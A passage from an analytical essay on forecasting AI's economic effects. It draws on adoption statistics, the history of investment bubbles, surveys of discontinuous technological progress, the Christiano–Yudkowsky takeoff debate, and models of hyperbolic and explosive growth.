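| Working hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | August 2025 | 1.6% |
| Firms that use AI | 2026 | 22% |

The first four come from Bick, Blandin and Deming. The last comes from a Census Bureau survey of firms. The share in that survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

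Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe and a programmer who works with AI all day each count as one user, so 55% of people can use AI while only 5.7% of working hours are spent with it. Dividing the 1.6% of working hours saved by that 5.7% suggests that an hour spent with AI saves about 17 minutes of work. Workers may overestimate the time they save, and output rises only if they use that time to produce something. The share of firms using AI has a different weakness, because a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank.

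Profits are a stricter test than adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies also report the volume of text their models process, but that volume is no better a measure of value. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried about a twentieth as much data as the internet's main links, yet Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that mobile companies earned about twice as much as internet providers. People will pay a good deal for a short call to say that a train is late, even though it uses very little data.

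Even universal use of a technology doesn't show that its economic effect is large. In slides on his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan observes that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy when it was new, but that the effect on productivity has been small. Whether it has been small is debatable, since nobody can cleanly separate the internet's contribution from that of computers, but user counts can't settle the question.

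### Boom, crash and wide use

The 100-day claim had a precedent in railways. Victorian promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate how much business a new line would get. In a story that Odlyzko quotes, one of them counted the sheep in a Wiltshire town on the day of its fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and then doubled or trebled the number for "development". He concluded that sheep alone would let the line pay 15%.

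Charles Mackay, who wrote the most famous book on financial manias, told readers in October 1845 that people had exaggerated the danger of a railway crisis. By 1850 railway shares had lost two-thirds of their value, according to Zweig's *The Extraordinary Popular Delusion of Bubble Spotting*. Trains kept running, and by Crafts's figures railways made their largest contribution to British growth over the next twenty years.

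The economist Carlota Perez generalized such cases into a sequence in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). A new group of technologies appears, and investors pour money into it until share prices lose touch with profits. After a crash, governments reform the rules, and businesses use the cheap infrastructure that the boom left behind. The technologies then spread widely over a long period until they mature. Perez found this pattern in early factories and canals; steam and railways; steel and heavy engineering; cars and mass production; and computing and telecoms.

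That makes five cases, and when she wrote, the fifth had only just reached its crash. Perez also chose where each revolution begins and ends, which leaves room to fit the sequence to the record. For mass production, for example, the turning point between the 1929 crash and wide deployment lasts more than a decade. Computing was the only case whose later stages she predicted, and it went less smoothly than the theory suggested. American productivity growth weakened after the mid-2000s, and the 2008 financial crisis was worse than the dot-com crash. In *The double bubble at the turn of the century* (2009), Perez treated the two crashes as parts of one turning point. That may be a good reading of events, but nobody could have used the theory in 2002 to predict how long the turning point would last.

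The forecast for AI depends on where AI falls in the sequence. If AI starts a sixth revolution, a crash and then a long period of growth lie ahead. But Perez argued in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) that AI is part of the computing revolution, whose great boom and crash have already happened.

The estimated risk of a crash after a boom depends on which past booms are counted. Goetzmann (2015) studied national stock markets since the start of the 20th century and found that after a market doubled in value, the chance that it gave back its gains was only about 10%, though we remember the booms that ended badly. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied individual American industries. Of 40 industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years, 21 then fell by 40% or more within the next two. The industry figure of about half is the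 closer comparison for AI companies, because investors can move money out of AI without taking it out of the stock market.

### AI spending and the telecoms boom

Like the telecoms companies, AI developers and their suppliers are building ahead of demand. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of that is for ordinary cloud computing, but the total, before adjusting for inflation, is more than three times what Odlyzko thought the telecoms industry had wasted worldwide over several years.

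AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than internet providers' revenue did in 2000. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, earned $2.5 billion from business internet connections that year, up 56% from $1.6 billion, while UUNET's chief scientist claimed that its network was growing tenfold a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. By late September 2026 it was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. If that is right, the evidence of demand for AI includes payments from customers as well as claims about usage.

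But revenue can grow quickly and still fall short of the investment. Suppose $725 billion of equipment lasts six years. Its owners must then earn about $120 billion a year from it, after running costs, just to recover what they spent. A second year of equal spending would add another $120 billion to that annual figure. Some of the present revenue could also disappear in a crash, because start-ups pay for AI services with investors' money, as many dot-com companies did for servers and advertising.

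An AI crash might leave less useful infrastructure behind than the internet crash did. Fibre lasts for decades, so later companies could buy unused cables cheaply and switch them on when demand arrived. AI chips lose most of their value within several years as better ones appear, though the buildings and power connections would last. Perez's account of why wide deployment follows a crash depends on useful infrastructure surviving it, so the account applies less strongly to AI.

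A collapse in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much for the profits they expected, not that AI had failed as a technology. People still wanted the internet when WorldCom fell. Progress in AI could slow after a collapse because developers would have less money for computing power, but existing models would work as well as before. A clearer sign of failure would be customers cancelling their subscriptions when suppliers raised prices enough to cover their costs.

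## Sudden jumps and poor first versions

People who argue about AI from famous cases such as electricity or nuclear power can pick the cases that suit them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to replace such anecdotes with a survey. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examines how often a single advance puts a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. The group studied this because a sudden jump in AI would leave less time to prepare and might let one group gain power over everyone else.

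### Turning an advance into years

To measure a jump, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress and worked out how many years the new record would have taken at that rate. They then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is worth 100 years of progress, so the jump, or discontinuity, is 95 years. If the record had instead been growing by a steady percentage, the formula is

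D = ln(y₁/y₀)/g − T

Here D is the size of the jump in years, y₀ and y₁ are the old and new records, g is the earlier yearly growth rate, and T is the time between the records.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Katja Grace gives round figures in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Explosives had therefore improved by ln(2/0.5)/1000, or 0.14% a year, and at that rate the jump would have taken ln(4500/2)/0.0014, or roughly 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact records and puts the figure at about 7,000 years.

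The size of the jump in years depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If we draw a straight line through the same round figures, explosives improved by 0.0015 units a year, and the jump equals about three million years of progress at that rate. All of these estimates are enormous, so the shape of the trend hardly matters for energy per kilogram. Which quantity we measure matters much more.

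| Measure (costs in 2014 dollars) | Conventional explosive | First nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, TNT = 1 | about 2 at best | about 4,500 |
| Cost of the energy in a ton of TNT, production only | $10,500 | $16,800 |
| The same, including the cost of development | not estimated | $111,000 |

Nuclear weapons brought no jump in explosive energy per dollar, and perhaps no progress at all. The comparison is rough, because the figure for conventional bombs covers only the TNT, at prices from around 1920. It also leaves out the cost of delivery. A single plane could carry a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same explosive energy in conventional bombs took a huge fleet. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing per person killed during the war, and about a tenth as much by 1950.

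One possible explanation for why cost might change more smoothly than power is that people start a project as soon as it is barely worth doing, so nothing is a great bargain when it first appears. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, doubted that this applied to the bomb. Nobody had rejected nuclear weapons as too expensive, because a few years earlier most physicists did not think them possible. She found it more plausible that people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones.

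### Ten large jumps in a chosen sample

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions for trends by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. They kept the suggestions they could find data for, so the trends they studied are not a random sample.

This gave them 38 trends, with 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 exceeded a hundred. Many of these mean little. Columbus's second voyage was a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, mainly because his first had been slow. The researchers therefore judged which jumps clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events passed this test with a jump of over a hundred years in at least one measure:

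- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor found in 1987

A large jump did not always matter much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. Penicillin was very important but caused no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis. Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as a ship's size, than in other measures (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps.

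The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how smooth trends can combine to produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which AI Impacts counts as 351 years of progress. But the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at only about 30 miles an hour, and liners matched that by 1909. Planes got faster every few years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean because none could fly that far. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected all the gains in speed at once. Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have foreseen a similar jump when missiles became able to cross the ocean.

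AI could produce a jump in the same way. Suppose a system works a hundred times faster than an accountant but makes too many mistakes for anyone to use it unsupervised. If its error rate falls steadily to a level clients accept, the speed of accounting may jump even though the system's own speed and accuracy did not. A forecaster would need to track the system's error rate as well as its speed.

### How far the base rate can be trusted

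Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, clear jump. The researchers had looked for abrupt cases, and they describe their result as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, so it shouldn't be read as AI's chance of one. In a quick survey of 50 technologies for *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere judged that 12 had a big jump. He guessed that only a third of these, or 8% of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

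Even if the sample had been random, we would still have to decide whether to count jumps per year or per data point. Grace reports that large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but made up 1.4% of new data points. If researchers improve some AI record twice a year for ten years, the yearly rate gives a 1% chance of a large jump in that time, while the rate per data point gives 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%. The rates differ so much because many of the old trends had centuries with hardly any records.

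Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. At the old growth rate for explosives, one 15% more powerful than its predecessors would have been a hundred-year jump. For a quantity that doubles every year, a hundred-year jump would have to multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A sudden tenfold improvement would count as little more than three years of progress, even if it put half an industry out of work. A low rate of hundred-year jumps therefore gives little reassurance that AI won't make sudden, disruptive advances.

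The survey shows that large jumps sometimes happen, and it identifies circumstances that make them more likely, such as thresholds and newly discovered physics. Knowing these circumstances helps a forecaster more than knowing the percentages.

### Why first versions are usually poor

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, noticed four patterns in how major technologies arrive and described them in a post for AI Impacts in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

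A new technology almost always starts out nearly useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first telegraph cable under the ocean took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner, and the cable failed within weeks. Alcock and Brown's flight, the first nonstop across the Atlantic, ended in a crash landing. Korzekwa's explanation is that people who want to reach a milestone first sacrifice everything it does not require. For example, Alcock and Brown's converted bomber needed range but did not need to carry bombs.

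The clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon, which was devastating from the start. Korzekwa attributes this to the war, the need for secrecy and the scarcity of nuclear material, which forced the designers to solve practical problems before testing anything. One reader replied that the physics explains it, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material and then releases a vast amount of energy. Korzekwa answered that a poor version was still possible, but it would have been too big rather than too weak, like one plutonium design that was too long to fit in an aircraft. On his account, first versions are poor when their builders can try again at little expense, as with the first laser, which also had a huge physical advantage over its rivals but was not very useful.

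Progress also tends to speed up after a major advance, since a crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960.

Computer hardware is the main counterexample, because its progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology. The MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, dates from 1959. It was slower and less reliable than its rival at first, as Korzekwa's first pattern implies, but computations per dollar grew at barely changed rates around that time, according to Nordhaus's figures. Poor first versions may help explain this smoothness. Buyers keep the old technology until the new one is slightly better, so the best available product improves smoothly.

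The third pattern is that lesser advances come before the famous one. Before the laser, engineers had built powerful arc lamps and then the argon flash, a lamp driven by explosives. Before penicillin, doctors already had a syphilis drug nicknamed the "magic bullet". But Korzekwa concedes that this pattern may appear only because most kinds of technology were accelerating between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention of that period followed unusually fast progress.

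Finally, experts often disagree until the end about what will work. Manhattan Project scientists disagreed widely about how powerful the first bomb would be, and some expected it to fail. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought highly of the design that won. By contrast, the teams that competed to fly across the Atlantic in 1919 seem to have had no fundamental disagreements.

### Technologies with a visible beginning

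Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically, and he thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. That estimate still allows fairly high confidence in each pattern. If the four were independent and equally likely to hold, each would have about an 84% chance of holding, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

A reader objected that Korzekwa's examples came largely from the survey of jumps, which favours technologies with a clearly identifiable first version. For example, we know the date of the first transatlantic flight but not of the first mobile phone that mattered. Korzekwa called the objection basically right and agreed that there may be no clear first version of an AI that changes the world. He added that some of his examples, such as penicillin, had turned out not to be jumps.

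The bias affects the four patterns differently. Choosing cases with a dramatic beginning makes a later change in the rate of progress easier to find, so the second pattern looks more common than it is. Why this choice would make first versions look worse is less clear. However, a historian who finds an early device useful can always name a cruder one before it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was good enough to drain mines, but we could instead count Thomas Savery's earlier machine or the steam toys of antiquity as the useless first version. We can test the pattern only if we say in advance what counts as the first version.

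### Will AI progress be gradual or abrupt?

In 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argued that because large jumps are rare, anyone who expects one around artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a specific reason. AI Impacts found the proposed reasons unconvincing.

One proposed reason to expect a sudden jump is that developers could run millions of copies of the first AGI as soon as they built it. The reply is that all software can be copied. A new audio player spreads to many computers, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse player. Copying therefore only enlarges a jump that has already happened.

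Another reason to expect a sudden jump comes from evolution. Human brains are not very different from those of our closest relatives, yet only humans build spacecraft, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. But according to the page, rather than engineering ability, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and early humans may not have been much better than other apes at either. AI developers aim directly at useful skills, so they are likely to build systems with partial versions of these skills before they build one that has them fully.

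Grace's argument assigns the burden of proof correctly, but its base rate was uncertain. When the page described the rate as extremely low, AI Impacts had verified about five large jumps. After the fuller survey in 2020, Grace wrote that jumps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question in a series of conversations published in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy quickly but without a sudden jump. He had earlier proposed a test of whether world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His case combined two generalisations: making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and more valuable goals already have more people working towards them. The Wright brothers could surprise the world because aviation was a tiny field and their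 first aeroplane was worth little. Such surprises are rarer in a field that attracts billions of dollars.

Yudkowsky accepted that progress often takes a great deal of work, but denied that this makes it smooth. He argued that sometimes a few dozen people are enough to build a technology with no predecessor that could do much of the same job. He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this analogy concerns what happens inside a single pile of uranium, not the jump in explosive power. If each fission causes 0.99 others on average, one fission leads to about a hundred in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.01, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Similarly, AI systems that improve themselves might achieve little until each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement.

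Christiano allowed that jumps can happen. He thought the case for one was stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. A physicist who had measured the masses of atoms could have calculated the size of that gap without any data on past explosives. In Mill's terms, the jump could be derived from known causes. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so Yudkowsky's threshold is possible, but nobody knows where it would be.

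The two made one forecast that has since been settled, on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. If we had thought the two views equally likely beforehand, we would now favour Yudkowsky's by at least two to one. But Google DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point the year before, and a near miss followed by success is the gradual path that Christiano expected, so he was wrong more about the speed of progress than about its smoothness.

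### A forecast based on expensive beginnings

Some forecasters have inferred from poor first versions that AI will take a long time to matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took transformative AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions, such as the invention of suitable algorithms, cheap robots and the absence of a major war, and estimated the chance of each given the ones before:

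0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The lowest figure, 16%, is for running costs below $25 an hour for each human worker replaced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of ten thousand. They wrote that it might need much more because "early versions are always crummy". They also expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years. The cost condition lowers the forecast a lot, but even if it were certain to be met, the product would be only 2.5%.

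Language models have since developed in a different order from the one this step assumes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 at a price of $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, or about 8 cents per thousand words. In July 2024 it began selling a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, for 60 cents per million tokens, and said that users preferred its answers to GPT-4's. The early models were already cheap but could not do most jobs. More capable later systems often use far more computation on each task, so the cost of replacing a worker is still uncertain.

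Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, and rapid progress in software does not refute it, because its standard is very demanding and includes robots. Its use of history is weaker, because Korzekwa reports that first versions are poor but then improve quickly. A forecaster who relies on the poor first versions should also allow for the quick improvement.

### Have language models fitted the patterns?

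Whether the first version of language models was poor depends on which model we call the first. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs that soon wandered off the subject, and few people had a practical use for it. ChatGPT was useful to millions of people within weeks. The pattern of poor first versions that later improve is easier to check for narrower abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and called the feature cumbersome and error-prone. Less than two years later, AI agents were skilled enough to break into Hugging Face.

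That is also an example of fast improvement after a poor start, and the 2026 benchmark scores include others. The second pattern requires that progress sped up, which is harder to establish. Researchers designed most current tests after language models had become good enough to attempt them, so there is seldom an earlier rate of progress to compare with.

AI fits the third pattern well. ChatGPT followed methods for representing words as lists of numbers (2013), neural networks for translation (2014) and the transformer (2017), the design behind nearly all large language models. AI also fits the fourth pattern, since experts disagreed throughout about whether larger models would keep getting better, and some still doubt that such models can lead to human-level AI. But this disagreement is weak evidence of a coming breakthrough, because experts have also disagreed about fusion power for decades.

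It matters whether the most powerful future systems develop more like the laser or the bomb. Developers can test and revise software cheaply, which favours poor early versions and gives people time to notice problems. But each new generation of the largest models costs more to train, and a company that can afford only one attempt has good reason to make it work. Korzekwa similarly wrote that if a government spent billions of dollars on an important new AI capability, even the first version might be advanced enough to be a major global risk.

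## Laws of accelerating growth

AI Impacts measured sudden jumps against a fairly steady earlier trend. Other writers think that long-run growth itself speeds up as population, output or knowledge increases. If that were a law, we could expect a dramatic acceleration without knowing which invention would cause it. Some of these writers have calculated a date for it.

### A population curve that reaches infinity in 2026

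Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they found that this formula fitted the estimates to within about 7%:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N grows toward infinity. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

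This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size. An exponentially growing population doubles at fixed intervals and never reaches infinity, but under this formula the population doubles roughly whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last.

The table compares the populations the formula gives with the actual populations. The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones come from the United Nations.

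| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 1% |

For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives 1.7 trillion people. About 8.3 billion were alive.

Total population was a poor warning sign that the curve was failing. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and from the mid-1970s it was below the rate in the formula. Someone tracking the growth rate could have seen the curve failing about twenty years before someone tracking the total.

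Von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure the distance from a date that the formula itself supplied, not from an observed event. They show that the older data lie on the same curve as the newer data, which is no evidence that the curve will continue.

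They offered a reason for the pattern. Animals in a crowded space compete for food, so their growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits of its environment. Technology had kept up with population for over a hundred generations, and they thought it would do so for at least three more. Their subtitle made the prediction conditional, with population approaching infinity if it grew as it had over the last two millennia. They recommended reducing the average family to just over two children, and expected this to be extraordinarily hard. The worldwide average has since fallen from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to between two and two and a half today, in most countries without coercion.

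### Henry Adams and Ray Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams had already calculated a similar date. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he began with the growth of coal mining, proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904, and later extended it to human thought. Coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Twelve more doublings by 2020 would have multiplied it by 4,096, but it grew roughly tenfold.

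Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so Adams needed another assumption to date the limit of thought. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he supposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. The predicted date therefore depended on when the mechanical phase ended, and Adams had no evidence that fixed that boundary.

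The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known modern version. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he argues that a new technology then takes over and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a "singularity" in 2045, when human and machine intelligence merge. An exponential curve has no special point, so he needed another criterion to set the date. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

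According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who argues this way must assume that the historical process stays much the same over the very long term. Knowing how AI systems work does not help justify this assumption, because the assumption is about history. They find a similar fault in Kurzweil's main opponent, Modis, who applied S-shaped curves to much more than energy. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States internet use has since passed 90%.

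Fisher and Severini conclude that such disagreements may never be fully resolved. That is too pessimistic when a forecaster can say what caused growth to accelerate, because we can then at least check whether the cause is still at work.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

Michael Kremer, an American economist, proposed such a cause. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. Better technology in turn feeds more people. Kremer started from a simple equation for output in a farming economy with a fixed amount of land:

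Y = Ap^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is a number below 1, since each additional worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is Y/p, or Ap^(α−1). Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises until income per person falls to a subsistence level, ȳ. Setting Ap^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

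Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population:

growth rate of A = gp

where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two relations gives

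growth rate of p = [g/(1 − α)] × p

If we write c for g/(1 − α), the number of people added each year is cp². The quantity 1/p then falls by c every year, in a straight line, and when it reaches zero the population is infinite. Calling that date t*, we get

p(t) = 1/[c(t* − t)]

This is von Foerster's formula with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

Suppose a population of one billion grows by 0.5% a year. After 100 years there are two billion people, and the population is growing by 1% a year. Fifty years later there are four billion, growing by 2%, and 25 years after that eight billion, growing by 4%. If the intervals keep halving, their total approaches 200 years, at which point the formula breaks down.

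Kremer tested the theory on societies that had lost contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger regions, which had begun with more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations. This comparison is better evidence than a growth curve because the regions' populations differed over the same period. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

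### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. The link from output to population eventually stopped holding. Kremer showed that population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes can rise in the meantime. Once incomes are high enough, parents respond to further increases by having fewer children.

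In the equations, population growth is then no longer tied to the growth of technology. If population stays constant at P, technology grows at the constant rate gP, so its growth is exponential and it no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. If new ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, a constant population will produce slower and slower growth.

The acceleration thus lasted only as long as its conditions did, as Popper said of trends. Kremer's account also covers the years both before and after the break, which von Foerster's formula does not. But he published it about thirty years after growth had peaked, so he explained the slowdown rather than predicted it.

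### Smooth acceleration or a few great changes?

Later researchers fitted similar curves to world economic output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) used estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and allowed for random shocks, so that one unusual century could make the next one unusual too. In the median outcome, output became infinite in about 2047. Roodman did not think this could literally happen, but he took it as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, and that an explosion or a collapse is more plausible than most people assume.

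Hanson (2000) instead fitted the long record with three successive periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Growth was fairly steady within each period and roughly a hundred times as fast as in the one before. He tentatively suggested that another such change might come within a century, and that output might then double in days or weeks. On this view, present growth need not be accelerating. A further speed-up would require something as new as farming or industry once was, and the record contains only two such changes.

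The two accounts have very different implications, but the data are too poor to decide between them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that most of the early figures are little better than guesses. He thought the evidence fitted roughly steady growth followed by an industrial revolution about as well as it fitted smooth acceleration.

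In Kremer's own table, population grew more slowly after it had become larger. It rose from 50 million to 150 million between 1000 BC and 200 BC, or by about 0.14% a year, but from 170 million to 220 million between AD 1 and AD 800, or by about 0.03% a year. The rule that growth speeds up as population rises seems to fit a million years of data mainly because growth was almost nil in the Stone Age and very fast after 1700. Hanson's account also includes both of these features.

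The studies also do not confirm each other, because they rely on much of the same data. Hanson used a series from the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong (1998). DeLong had found that income and population growth were related between about 1850 and 1950, and he used this relation to estimate incomes for earlier periods in which nobody had measured them. His output figures are therefore partly derived from population figures. Kremer, DeLong and Hanson all took most of their early population figures from one atlas, published by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones in 1978. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that the main rival dataset also draws heavily on this atlas for its figures before 1500.

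### Buying workers instead of raising them

Higher economic output stopped leading to population growth, but it could perhaps fund AI systems that do the same work as people. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as converting money into researchers. The feedback loop would then no longer depend on how many children people want.

Economists have made the idea more exact. Tom Davidson set out the case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides. They call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% in a year, compared with about 3% now. Their basic model is

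Y = AK^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

K is everything that investment can buy for production, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. I is spending on research, λ measures how much additional spending speeds up discovery, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if

λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the American economy, based on a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Technology then improves by about 25% with each doubling of research spending, since 2^0.32 is about 1.25. Investment at present goes into machines and buildings, which earn about a third of income, so suppose β is 0.35. If we double both capital and research, output rises by a factor of 2^(0.35 + 0.32), or about 1.6. Because output less than doubles, reinvestment alone cannot keep growth accelerating.

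If AI can do all human work, investment can double the workers along with their tools. That makes β equal to 1, and the doubling raises output by a factor of 2^1.32, or 2.5. Each round of investment pays for a proportionally larger one. The condition still holds if β is only 0.7, so land or energy could limit output somewhat without stopping the acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that growth could be explosive even without new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that enough computing power to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by over 30% a year if the world invested at least a fifth of its income, as many countries do. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If the true figure is ten times their best guess, the world would have to invest all of its income to grow that fast. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment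 needed, and the cost of robots would increase it.

Davidson estimated a probability of about 30% for explosive growth this century if AI becomes capable enough. Erdil and Besiroglu consider widespread automation followed by explosive growth about as likely as not. They warn against placing much confidence in their estimate because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

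### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and the lack of precedent

A common objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. This refutes any argument that technology accelerates by itself, but not Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, because their condition already includes Bloom's figures. The dispute is about whether AI would supply researchers faster than ideas become harder to find.

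Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose that AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and that workers move to the remaining 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

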